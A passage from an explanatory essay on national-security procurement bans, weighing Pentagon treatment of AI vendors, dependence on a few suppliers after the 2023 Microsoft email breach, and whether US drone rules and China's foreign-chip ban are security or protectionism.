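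Officials didn't designate Microsoft a supply chain risk, and the following May they chose it as one of eight companies for classified networks. They did designate Anthropic, which said in sworn statements that its staff could not reach a deployed model. One explanation is that Microsoft stopped when the Pentagon objected and Anthropic refused. Another is that the Pentagon could hardly function without Microsoft, whose software runs on most of its office computers. Either way, the severity of the response did not match how much access a potential saboteur would have had.

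### Relying on a few large vendors

Barring suppliers also leaves fewer of them, and a flaw in one that remains can affect many buyers at once. In 2023 hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key, used it to forge credentials, and read email at the State and Commerce Departments, including the commerce secretary's. A federal review board concluded the next year that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. The intrusion affected several agencies because they all bought from the same American company, though it wasn't supply-chain compromise in the strict sense, since the attackers hadn't altered any product before delivery.

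The Pentagon is responding by using more AI vendors, and the agreements of May 2026 help. Kahn thinks users with access to several models also learn to compare answers and notice that the models differ, which could expose a fault in one of them.

The hardware is less diverse than the models, most of which depend on NVIDIA's chips and the data centres of a few cloud companies. The NSA's difficulty with Mythos also shows that a contract with another vendor is of little use without the computers to run its model. Extra chips would have given the agency more choice than extra contracts.

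Concentration has advantages too. A large company can afford a security team, a Top Secret clearance and 200 days of testing, and inspectors can study three models more closely than 30. A foreign intelligence service might find a ten-person start-up easier to penetrate. The best number of vendors is probably small, as long as they don't all share an underlying dependency.

### Security or protectionism?

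China's government says Washington uses an overly broad definition of national security to hold back Chinese companies, and DJI has made a similar complaint in court. Some evidence supports this complaint. In 2021 a Pentagon analysis of two DJI drones made for government users reportedly found no malicious code. The Pentagon said the release of that finding was unauthorised and kept its ban. American drone makers, including Skydio, have lobbied for restrictions on DJI, and Lord complained in 2019 as much about cheap imports as about spying.

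Defenders of the bans reply that a clean test result applies only to the version tested. DJI can send its drones new software at any time, and Chinese law can compel companies to assist the country's intelligence services. The bans' defenders also argue that an army needs manufacturers it can count on in a war, whatever the product contains. Skydio's loss of its battery supplier is good evidence for this. If China would cut off an American company over sales to Taiwan, it would also stop selling drones to the US Army during a war there.

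That second argument, about foreign dependency, is strong. It is a reason to openly support a domestic industry, but not to tell the public that a particular drone is spying on them.

How a rule treats allies helps distinguish security concerns about China from industrial policy. Section 889 let orders go to suppliers in Sweden, Finland and South Korea, and the Pentagon's first Blue UAS list included a French company, as one would expect if the concern was China. In December 2025, however, the FCC stopped approving new drone models from any foreign country. About two weeks later it exempted drones on the Pentagon's list and those with enough American content until the end of 2026. A Swiss or Japanese drone poses little risk of Chinese sabotage unless it has Chinese parts, and a rule about parts would address that risk, so the broader ban looks much more like industrial policy.

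China's rule for state-funded data centres fails the same test, since it excludes all foreign AI chips, not only those that might carry an American tracker. Beijing had wanted its own chip industry for years before anyone mentioned backdoors in the H20. But a protectionist motive doesn't rule out a real danger, in China or in the United States. A government can fear a foreign chip and also welcome a reason to buy a local one, and outsiders who see only the ban can't reliably tell how much each reason counted.
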